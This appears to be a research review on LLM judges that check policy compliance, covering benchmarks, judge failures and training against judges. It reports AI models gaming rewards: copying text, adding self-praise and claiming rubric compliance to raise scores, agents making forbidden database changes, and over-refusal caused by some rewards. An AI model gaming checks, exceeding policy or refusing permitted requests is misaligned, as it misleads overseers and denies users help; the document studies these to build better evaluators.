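*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM judges can find violations in long conversations. It uses 318 simulated customer-service conversations in healthcare, insurance and air travel, which average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. For every turn by the service agent, the judge has to name the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent broke it.

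To create violations, the researchers had an LLM rewrite some guidelines so that following the new version would break the original. They replaced 30% of the guidelines for the steps of a task, and in half the conversations they also replaced one guideline that applies only under a certain condition. The simulated agent followed the altered document, while the judge received the original. The labels were automatic because the software recorded which guideline the agent was following at each turn.

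Yang and colleagues also selected for difficult cases. They kept an altered guideline only if one LLM confirmed that it had changed the agent's reply and another LLM failed to detect a violation in that reply. This makes the test hard, but it also favors mistaken labels, because the second LLM may have been right that there was no violation. A human expert disagreed with 16 of 100 of its decisions.

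One of the benchmark's labels looks doubtful. A guideline says that callers who report a damaged mobility aid and want compensation must be transferred "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent began taking details for a claim about a broken wheelchair. The benchmark labels this a violation because the agent didn't transfer the caller. GPT-5 accepted it as a claims workflow, and many readers would agree.

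The table shows the range of each judge's scores across the three industries. To score on a compliant turn, a judge had to name the right guideline and report no violation. On a violating turn, it only had to report a violation.

| Judge | Compliant turns | Violating turns | Whole conversation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
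| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 86–90% | 82–86% | 34–42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because errors accumulate over a conversation. If a judge got 95% of turns right and its errors were independent, it would get every turn right in only about 43% of conversations of average length. Newer models would probably do better, but an operator who needs every verdict in a conversation to be correct needs very high accuracy on each turn.

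None of the judges was an entailment model. The closest in form were reward models that are trained on people's preferences between responses and return a single number for each reply. One of them was right on 95% to 97% of compliant turns but detected only 35% to 47% of violations. Another detected 90% to 96% of violations but was right on only 14% to 25% of compliant turns.

#### Too strict and too lenient

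Yang and colleagues examined 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns and 256 on violating ones. The most common cause was matching the turn to the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns and 70% of those on violating turns.

This mistake can be harmless when the agent complies with the policy. For example, one agent said a polite goodbye after transferring a caller to a human. GPT-5 correctly reported no violation, but its answer counted as an error because it cited the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls. The same mistake hides the violation when the agent does break the policy. The agent's wrong behavior resembles what another step of the task requires, so the judge checks it against that step and passes it.

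In the remaining errors on compliant turns, GPT-5 often added requirements that the guideline didn't contain. One guideline required the agent to read back the exact timeframe of a request. The caller had asked for documents from "this year's policy term", and the agent repeated those words, but GPT-5 reported a violation because the agent hadn't given calendar dates. In the remaining errors on violating turns, GPT-5 accepted behavior that was similar but not equivalent to what the guideline required, or overlooked a missing step, such as a request to upload a document.

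A judge can make both kinds of error if it compares the reply with its own idea of good service. It would then reject permitted replies that are unusual and accept forbidden ones that seem reasonable. This is only one possible explanation, since the error counts don't show how GPT-5 reached its verdicts.

#### A small judge trained for the task

The fine-tuned judge in the last row is a much smaller model than GPT-5. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 airline examples, each with reasoning that GPT-5 wrote after being given the correct answer. The share of violations it detected rose from about 30% to nearly 90%, including in healthcare and insurance, which were not in its training data.

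This is good evidence that a small model can learn the task, but weaker evidence that it would work on real conversations, because the same process generated the training and test data. The model could have learned how altered guidelines change an agent's wording, and Sadhu and colleagues' word counts show that such clues exist.

### One rule among 57

An LLM judge's verdict on a rule can depend on which other rules accompany it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six LLM judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge assessed each rule separately, and then all 57 in a single response.

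Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge received the full set of rules than when it received one rule alone. The rate was lower with the full set in almost all these cases. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a violation when it received only the rule about regulated advice, but found no violations when it received the full set.

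The judges' verdict on the full set nearly always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same response. The change therefore came when they assessed each rule, not when they combined their findings.

Liao and colleagues also measured how often a judge's verdict on a set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules. A judge that finds a violation when checking one rule alone should also find a violation when checking the set. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase is expected from the number of rules alone, since each added rule is another chance for a false alarm.

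The study has no correct labels, so it can't show which verdict was wrong. Judging a rule alone can be too strict. Many of the largest shifts were on rules of style, such as "Be creative", which a plain factual answer might break if judged by that rule alone. Rules can also legitimately limit each other, as when a user asks for a roast. But all six judges were less likely to report violations of a rule against pursuing goals other than the assigned ones, and OpenAI presumably doesn't want advice about tone to weaken that rule.

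Making the judge go through the rules one by one does not reliably make it more consistent. It reduced inconsistency for three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Glimmer.

An entailment model with the behavior as its premise avoids this problem because each run includes only one hypothesis, but judging every rule alone causes false alarms. If the policy is the premise, neighboring rules are part of the input and could affect an encoder too, though the study tested only LLMs.

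### A consistent judge that passed forbidden actions

Rules for AI agents often cover their actions as well as their words. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and can change a company's database. In one episode, the agent canceled an airline reservation at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the LLM judge passed the episode.

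Im ran 2,160 such episodes with an airline and a shop. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, received the transcript and the record of the agent's actions. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's answer key on only 56.2% of episodes. The study's counts imply the judge passed about 96% of all episodes. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would agree about 90% of the time, so the 98.2% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

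Two people also labeled 120 episodes without seeing the answer key. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 episodes, the agent made a change it should not have made at all. The table shows how different methods did on the 120 episodes. The LLM judges received full transcripts. The simple check is a program that compares whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred.

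| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on policy compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 59.9% |
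| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 46.0% |
| Simple check | 0 | 24 | 2 | 59.5% |
| Answer key | 0 | 40 | 9 | 65.3% |
| Always "compliant" | 11 | 0 | 0 | 68.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini was barely distinguishable from a judge that passes everything, and the policy document made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better without the policy. With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people had judged correct in every respect. The document made Sol stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones.

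#### Nothing beat "always compliant"

On policy compliance, no method scored above the 68.8% that an operator would get by calling every episode compliant. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Sol with the policy was clearly worse.

The labels are part of the problem, because the two annotators at first agreed on compliance in only 65% of episodes, compared with 84% for whether the agent had handled the request correctly. They then decided to judge compliance by the final outcome, so that an agent that corrected a mistake during the conversation could still count as compliant, and labeled the episodes again. Agreement rose to 74%, but κ stayed at about 0.31 because both annotators labeled more episodes compliant, which makes chance agreement more likely.

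The two annotators, Im and a colleague, settled their remaining disagreements in a meeting. Outsiders might have decided some cases differently, so the low scores don't show that judges can't assess compliance.

#### What the simple check knew

The simple check caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model. It used the record of the agent's actions to determine whether the database had changed, and the benchmark's answer key to determine whether the task called for a change. The LLM judges had the record but not the answer key, so they had to work out from the conversation and the policy whether a change was called for.

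The perfect score follows from the definitions. Im counted a change as forbidden only if people judged the decision wrong and the answer key called for no change. The check reports every change that the answer key didn't call for, so it couldn't have missed one. The broader column is a fairer test. There, the check caught 24 of 53 wrong decisions. Most of those it missed were changes that the task called for but the agent made with the wrong details or at the wrong time.

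Most operators don't have an answer key. Im suggests recording in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change. This would work for requests that should never lead to one. It would be harder for cancellations, which the airline's policy allows only under some conditions, because someone would have to write those conditions as code.

### When shortening the evidence hides a fact

Developers may shorten long records before giving them to a judge, which can remove a fact the judge needs. Im also tested an LLM that checked each proposed change before the agent made it. To limit length, the software gave this LLM at most the last 20 messages and only the first 800 characters of each.

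In one episode, a shop's agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a database result, so the checker never received it. The checker rejected the change five times, repeatedly on the grounds that the conversation hadn't confirmed the status. In another episode, the software dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, so the checker had no evidence of who the customer was and rejected a valid cancellation and return.

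Both rejections were reasonable given the input, so a more capable checker might have made them too. About 59% of the shop's database results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of the airline's. Im didn't measure how many wrong rejections the cuts caused overall.

### Violations that the transcript can't reveal

Even the full transcript may not contain the fact that decides whether an agent broke the policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share a folder of onboarding documents with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains an employee handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. Nothing in the request or the list of files reveals that the third is a staff-planning document that only human resources and managers may see, or that someone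 had put it in the folder temporarily.

No judge could reliably catch such a violation from the transcript. If the same sheet were open to all staff at a second company, the transcript there would be identical, but the action would comply with policy. A judge that sees only the transcript can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't reliably get both right.

Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones. In some of the risky cases, the violation depends on several steps. For example, an assistant reads a document meant for a business partner, then a confidential financial report, and then emails the partner a summary of both. The assistant is allowed to read both documents, and the email is a violation only because the report is confidential, which the assistant has no way to know.

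When five leading models acted as the assistant, 90% to 98% of the risky cases ended in a violation. One automatic check, which searched the visible text for patterns such as sums of money and the word "salary", caught 40% of violations. Another, which had a complete record of who could receive each document and which contacts were still active, caught 88%.

The comparison favors the second check, because the researchers designed it for these cases and gave it all the hidden facts. The first check is also cruder than an LLM judge, so a judge could catch more than 40% from the text. Still, the difference shows how much a check's success depends on facts that companies often already store elsewhere.

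Putting general rules in the assistants' prompts, without the facts about particular files and people, reduced violations in the risky cases from 95% to 41%. The assistants still couldn't know which documents were restricted, so they may simply have become more cautious. The reported errors on safe cases include only violations, so it is unclear how often the assistants refused unnecessarily.

### Telling reading errors from missing information

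An operator can often separate the two by giving the same judge the missing material and running it again. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, did this with three LLM judges. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its sources didn't say. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was given the sources, it pointed to a passage that gave a price range.

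On a larger set of claims, the three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty claims and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing would score about 0.5. The judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten, but having the source affected accuracy much more than the choice of judge did. Most of the errors made without the source came from missing information.

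However, missing information doesn't seem to explain the weaker judges' errors on the forbidden database changes. The annotators recognized all 11 changes as wrong from the policy, the transcript and the record of actions. GPT-4.1-mini had nearly the same material and passed them all. It had failed to use what it already had, so more information wouldn't have been the obvious remedy.

Judges can miss more errors when they are given everything that might be relevant. When Kumar and colleagues placed the right source among ten irrelevant documents, judges found 2 to 5 percentage points fewer of the errors. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, judges kept 98% of the detection rate they had with the full source. A short, well-chosen extract is therefore often enough, as long as the selection step doesn't leave out an exception.

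That is encouraging for entailment models, which need short inputs. In the same study, a small entailment model linked each claim to its evidence in the source. On answers that stayed close to their source, it found 92.7% of the errors, while an LLM judge given the same source found 91.5%. It also raised a quarter fewer false alarms than the judge. On summaries, which reword their sources more freely, its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. An entry in an agent's action record, such as "cancel_reservation", is also worded very differently from a typical rule, so an operator would probably need to restate it as a plain sentence before an entailment model could judge it.

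## Does a judge stay reliable once models are trained against it?

A judge often becomes less reliable once developers train a model to get higher scores from it. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes, so a cue that rarely matters in a one-off test can become common in the trained model's answers. But this doesn't always happen. In one study, using an entailment model as the reward doubled the share of summaries that people found accurate.

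### How optimization magnifies an error

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a judge overrates answers that contain a certain phrase, and 2% of a chatbot's answers contain it. The flaw affects only those 2% in an ordinary test, but training gives such answers extra reward, so the phrase becomes more frequent and the judge's average error grows.

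Selecting answers by score has a similar effect without any training. If an operator generates 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and the phrase outweighs everything else in the score, about 28% of the chosen answers will contain it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving an LLM judge a known flaw, a bonus added to its score whenever an answer had a surface feature such as particular words or self-praise. They then trained a small model on the combined score. In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while its score without the bonus leveled off or fell. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover in time. On a health benchmark, training with the unaltered judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training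 with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The model exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. A model trained against an entailment judge would probably exploit word overlap early, because text that supports a hypothesis usually shares words with it.

A judge's overall agreement with people can also overstate how well it selects answers. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47, but choosing the top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

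### An entailment model as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a model to summarize BBC articles in one sentence. The article was the premise and the summary was the hypothesis. Their entailment model had 11 billion parameters, far more than the usual encoders. The reward for a whole summary was

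reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log(p_old / p_new)

p_old is the probability that the original summarizer would write this summary, and p_new is the same probability for the summarizer in training. The second term penalizes summaries that the original summarizer was unlikely to write, so a larger α keeps the new summarizer closer to the original.

| Measure | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
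|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the training judge | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Covers the important points, according to people | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Concise, according to people | 35% | 45% | 61% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of tokens that appear in the article | 69% | 72% | 75% |

People rated summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each. The summaries became shorter and used more of the articles' vocabulary, but they still contained few long copied passages. An automatic measure of accuracy that was not part of the reward also improved.

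The judge was far more generous than people, by about 37 points before training and 38 after training with the lighter penalty. So training made the summaries more accurate without making the judge much less reliable. But training couldn't correct errors that the judge missed. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the best version, and 28 of these contained small additions, such as a job title that wasn't in the article. The judge had accepted most of those.

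Some of the improvement came from summaries that said less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27, the summarizer dropped a detail, and in 13 it used a broader description, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". This is usually fine in a news summary, but a chatbot that became vaguer about medical emergencies could break fewer prohibitions and also be less useful.

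The smallest summarizer, with 220 million parameters, took this to an extreme and wrote summaries half as long as the reference summaries. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, had already found that very short sentences could get misleadingly high entailment scores. They corrected for this by multiplying the score by the summary's length relative to a reference summary.

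### When copying earns the reward

Newer results on longer answers are less encouraging. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions using retrieved passages. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model that estimates whether the passages support a sentence, much the same task as entailment. The reward was the share of sentences it judged supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions.

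| Training | Judge's score | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Judge's score only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three kinds of training raised the judge's score but made the responses less likely to contain the correct answer. The penalty for drifting, which Roit and colleagues had also used, prevented extra copying but led to more refusals. The penalty for copying made the model refuse most questions.

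The reason is that a copied sentence is almost certain to have support. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, the reward is

reward = s_own + ρ × (s_copied − s_own)

where s_own and s_copied are the shares of original and copied sentences that the judge accepts. Suppose it accepts 80% of the model's own sentences and 95% of copied ones. Copying half the sentences raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.875, although the model's own sentences are no more accurate.

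Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if it was mostly not copied, added information beyond the question, and was supported by the passages. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of the models' own sentences typically fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. When people checked one model, they found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. The new reward also made the models refuse less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

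An accurate judge of one quality can be a poor reward if the reward ignores other qualities. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of correct facts raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

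### Written rules as rewards

The best evidence that rule-based rewards can improve an AI system's behavior comes from OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers broke a policy into plain statements, such as that a response contains a short apology or criticizes the user. An LLM judge estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to a general reward for helpfulness.

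Researchers on the team then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The model trained this way avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of acceptable requests. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided disallowed content in every case but answered only 84.7% of acceptable requests. Training with the rules was therefore slightly less safe but led to far fewer needless refusals. The helpfulness reward probably contributed to this result, since it made refusing everything a poor strategy. The judge was also accurate, labeling 93.6% of statements correctly in a test. With smaller judges, the trained models refused more acceptable requests.

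Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's quality affects how reliable it stays during training. They trained a model on medical questions against a rubric, a list of criteria for each answer, with either a weak or a strong LLM judge. A panel of three leading LLMs checked the results. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the criteria. But early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, and this share rose to 65%. With the stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

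A better judge didn't fix problems with the rules. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalized errors. A policy of mostly prohibitions has the opposite imbalance, so training on it alone would be more likely to produce refusals and empty answers.

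### Answers that claim to comply

Training can also teach a model to assert that it has followed the rules. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this in a model that first learned from example answers written to satisfy a rubric and then trained against an LLM judge. By the end, a word search flagged 75.2% of its answers to science questions for statements about the rubric or the answer's own merits. When the same judge regraded these answers with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For another model, which instead received feedback on its own answers during the first stage, only 1.7% of answers were flagged and regrading barely changed the score. The outcome therefore depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

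*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how compliant-sounding statements affect a judge that applies broad principles, but did not train any model. Its benchmark, Principle-Bench, has 168 scenarios about advertising cryptocurrency products, based on two principles of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. The scenarios consist of 100 originals, 30 paraphrases, 10 borderline cases and 28 altered cases with added statements that point toward the wrong verdict.

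The main judge was gpt-oss:120b, an LLM with open weights.

| Principle | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, clear and not misleading | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Consumer Duty | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Sarkar attributes the difference to the kind of statement added. The Consumer Duty cases contained short factual assertions, which the judge accepted as evidence that the promotion complied. The cases for the other principle contained general claims about quality, such as that the promotion was fair, and the judge gave them less credit. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by adding the same kind of statement for both principles.

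The size of the drop is very uncertain. An accuracy of 0.27 fits 4 correct verdicts out of 15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52%. The accuracy of 0.74 may also be the wrong baseline, because it covers all the original Consumer Duty cases, while the altered ones were non-compliant promotions. If "compliant" is the positive class, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that nearly all the judge's errors on the original cases were non-compliant promotions that it passed. It would then have caught only about half of the non-compliant promotions even without added statements, so the statements may have lowered its accuracy by closer to 20 points than 47.

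The labels are another weakness. The LLM was told which verdict to write each scenario for, and that verdict became the label. The same LLM then judged the scenarios, and no outside expert checked the labels. Some altered cases may also be open to dispute, because a factual assertion, if true, can change whether a promotion complies.

Sarkar ran a second judge from another developer to check whether the cases were at fault. Chance-corrected agreement between the two judges was only 0.16 on the altered Consumer Duty cases, compared with 0.49 on the originals. Sarkar attributes the weakness to the model, but ambiguous cases could also make two judges disagree. Principle-Bench is a good reason to test a judge on such statements, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often they would succeed.

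### Telling better behavior from a better score

A model's score can rise because the model has improved or because it has learned to exploit the judge, so an operator needs a measure that training didn't optimize. The most convincing measure is ratings by people who don't know which model wrote each answer, and such ratings support the gains that Roit et al., Mu et al. and Pham et al. reported.

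A second judge is cheaper and can run throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge for health questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the same answers. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined. A constant bias in the training judge can't explain this, because the two scores would still rise and fall together. However, Claude's errors could have changed as the answers did, and two LLMs can share a flaw. Randomly leaving out some of the grading criteria at each step reduced the later decline in Claude's score but didn't prevent it.

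An operator using a compliance judge should also track refusals, answer length and usefulness. Suppose training on the dose rule lowers a chatbot's reported violation rate from 10% to 1%. People would need to check a fresh sample of its answers, including ones the judge passed, because the judge's accuracy was measured earlier on a different mix of answers. If they also find few violations, and the chatbot still answers harmless questions about medicine, the improvement is probably real. If they find violations in 6% of answers, much of the apparent improvement came from answers the judge wrongly passed.

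## What makes a compliance judge more reliable?

Compliance judges improve most when developers split a rule into factual questions or train the judge on the same content under different rules. Having the judge reason before giving a verdict often helps too, but it takes longer. For exact rules, ordinary code can replace the judge. The evidence comes from LLMs and guard models, so any benefit to entailment encoders is an inference.

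### Splitting a rule into questions

Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, checked non-disclosure agreements against a company's internal guidelines. One of their examples concerns definitions of confidential information that are too broad. An LLM first restated the guideline to cover different wordings and a case that the original had left out. It then turned the result into five yes-or-no questions, which in short are:

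1. Does the definition cover written information?
2. Does written information need a confidentiality label to count?
3. Does the definition cover spoken information?
4. Does spoken information need written confirmation to count?
5. Does the agreement waive labeling altogether?

A formula combines the answers:

violation = (Q1 and not Q2) or (Q3 and not Q4) or Q5

Suppose an agreement covers both written and spoken information, and requires labels on documents but no written confirmation of conversations. The answers are then yes, yes, yes, no and no. These make the formula's second bracket true, so the agreement breaks the guideline. The LLM only answers the questions from the relevant clauses, and the solver Z3 applies the formula to determine whether the agreement complies.

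The test covered 95 guidelines and five contracts, for a total of 475 decisions. The company's legal team verified the labels. All the methods below except the one in the last row used GPT-4.1.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 on violations |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 0.74 |
| Guideline and contract in one prompt | 75.8% | 0.42 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 75.1% | 0.42 |
| Always "compliant" | 86.5% | None found |

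Malik and colleagues put the compliant share at roughly 70%, but the last row implies 86.5%, which leaves about 64 violations. Direct prompting did worse than calling everything compliant because it raised many false alarms. Depending on the contract, only 18% to 50% of its reported violations were real, compared with 48% to 84% for PolicyGuard.

Much of the gain came from stating the rules more clearly. Adding the restated rule to the prompt, without any questions or formula, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. The full system added another nine percentage points and was more consistent, giving the right answer in all ten runs for 92.1% of decisions, compared with 69.1% for direct prompting.

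The comparison somewhat favors PolicyGuard, because the researchers tested each rule on a passage that should violate it and had an LLM repair the rule if it failed, but they didn't tune the prompts this way. The gap may also be smaller for newer models. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 of 0.65 from the raw guidelines, while PolicyGuard reached 0.71 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test covers one company's contracts, not the behavior of AI systems.

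Wrong answers can still produce wrong verdicts. Suppose an agreement covers only written information and requires labels, so the right answers are yes, yes, no, no and no. An error on question 1 or 4 alone doesn't change the verdict, but an error on question 2, 3 or 5 causes a false alarm. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the verdict is right about 86% of the time.

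The advantage is that people can find and fix the faulty part. One question asked whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", so the LLM could overlook a requirement to mark it at another time. Rewording the question fixed this without changing the formula. In another case, the answers were right but the formula was too broad.

### Checking that the translation matches the rule

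If the questions or formula misstate the rule, the judge will be consistently wrong. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) tested a way to catch such mistakes. An LLM turned 714 sentences from software requirements into formal rules about who may, must or must not do what. Software then turned each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate LLM call judged whether the original sentence stated that rule. This is close to an entailment task, with the original sentence as the premise and the rewritten rule as the hypothesis.

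The researchers had marked 31 of the 714 translations as wrong. The check sent 75 sentences to human review, including 26 of the 31 wrong translations. Of the other 49 sentences, 24 had minor problems and 25 had none. A reviewer could therefore find most of the errors by reading about a tenth of the sentences.

Simple programs, as well as the LLM judge, helped catch errors. In 18 of the 31 errors, the translation had recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing contains another, which left no rule to write back. The programs caught most of these 18. One flags sentences that contain phrases such as "is presented with" but whose translation contains no permission, and 10 of the 11 sentences it flagged were real errors. These programs depend on how the documents are worded, so they may catch fewer errors in other documents.

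The check caught only one of the four translations that had dropped a condition. A translation that turns "Students may register until Friday" into "Students may register" keeps most of the original wording, so the change is easy to miss. The researchers also deliberately inserted 650 errors, and the LLM judge found 94.6% of them. But these were errors such as wrong actors and reversed permissions, not dropped conditions, so the figure is probably too high for policies with many exceptions.

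An entailment encoder could run this check with little compute because both texts are short. But BERT also failed on dropped conditions in HANS, so an encoder might well miss the same errors.

### Training on the same content under different rules

A judge trained on fixed labels can learn to treat certain content as a violation regardless of the rule. If the training data labels the same content as a violation under one rule and compliant under another, the content alone no longer predicts the label. Debiased training, by contrast, reduces reliance only on the cues that a deliberately biased model has learned.

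Bai, He and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SingGuard* to train a guard model for text and images. They took labeled content, edited the rule that applied to it, for example by broadening it, narrowing it or adding an exemption, and then relabeled the content under the edited rule. A photo of a sword in a museum might break a rule against images of weapons but comply once the rule exempts museum exhibits. They also varied how they presented the policy, giving the model the whole policy, a few rules or a reworded version. Other models checked that the new labels fitted the edited rules.

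The table shows accuracy on 2,000 examples, grouped by the correct verdict before and after a policy change. SingGuard reasoned before answering.

| Correct verdict, before → after | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Violation → violation | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Compliant → violation | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Compliant → compliant | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Violation → compliant | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

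SingGuard seems better than Qwen at enforcing new prohibitions. It detected 66% of violations, compared with 45% for Qwen, and its false alarm rate was only slightly higher, at 18% against 16%, so the gain is probably not just a result of being stricter. It was no better at accepting content that the policy had come to allow, which is a problem for rules with exemptions.

It is unclear how much the edited rules contributed, because SingGuard also trained on millions of other examples. The researchers also generated the training and test rules in similar ways, so the results may not carry over to policies that other people write.

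#### Comparing two policies directly

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, though only for images. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or had a medical context, and a majority vote decided each fact. A program then applied the policy to those facts. An image showing nudity in a medical context, for example, could be acceptable under a policy for medical education but not under one for families.

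The second stage of training used pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another permits it. For each pair, the researchers added this penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_permit))

Here s_block and s_permit are the model's scores for "violation" under the two policies, and m is the gap the researchers want between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the penalty is 0.8. It falls to zero once s_block exceeds s_permit by at least 1. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score under both policies, so its penalty is always m.

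The next table covers policies that were not in the training data. The last column shows how often a model judged both cases correctly in pairs that have the same image but opposite correct verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 50.7% | 0.12 | 0% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9% | 0.67 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9% | 0.58 | 48.4% |
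| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 0.74 | 55.9% |

Training helped a lot, although Gemini was still more accurate overall. When Song and colleagues left out the penalty but kept the extra training data, the 7B model's average F1 on familiar and new policies fell from 0.77 to 0.59, below the 0.73 it had reached before the second stage. The benefit therefore came from comparing the two policies rather than from the extra examples.

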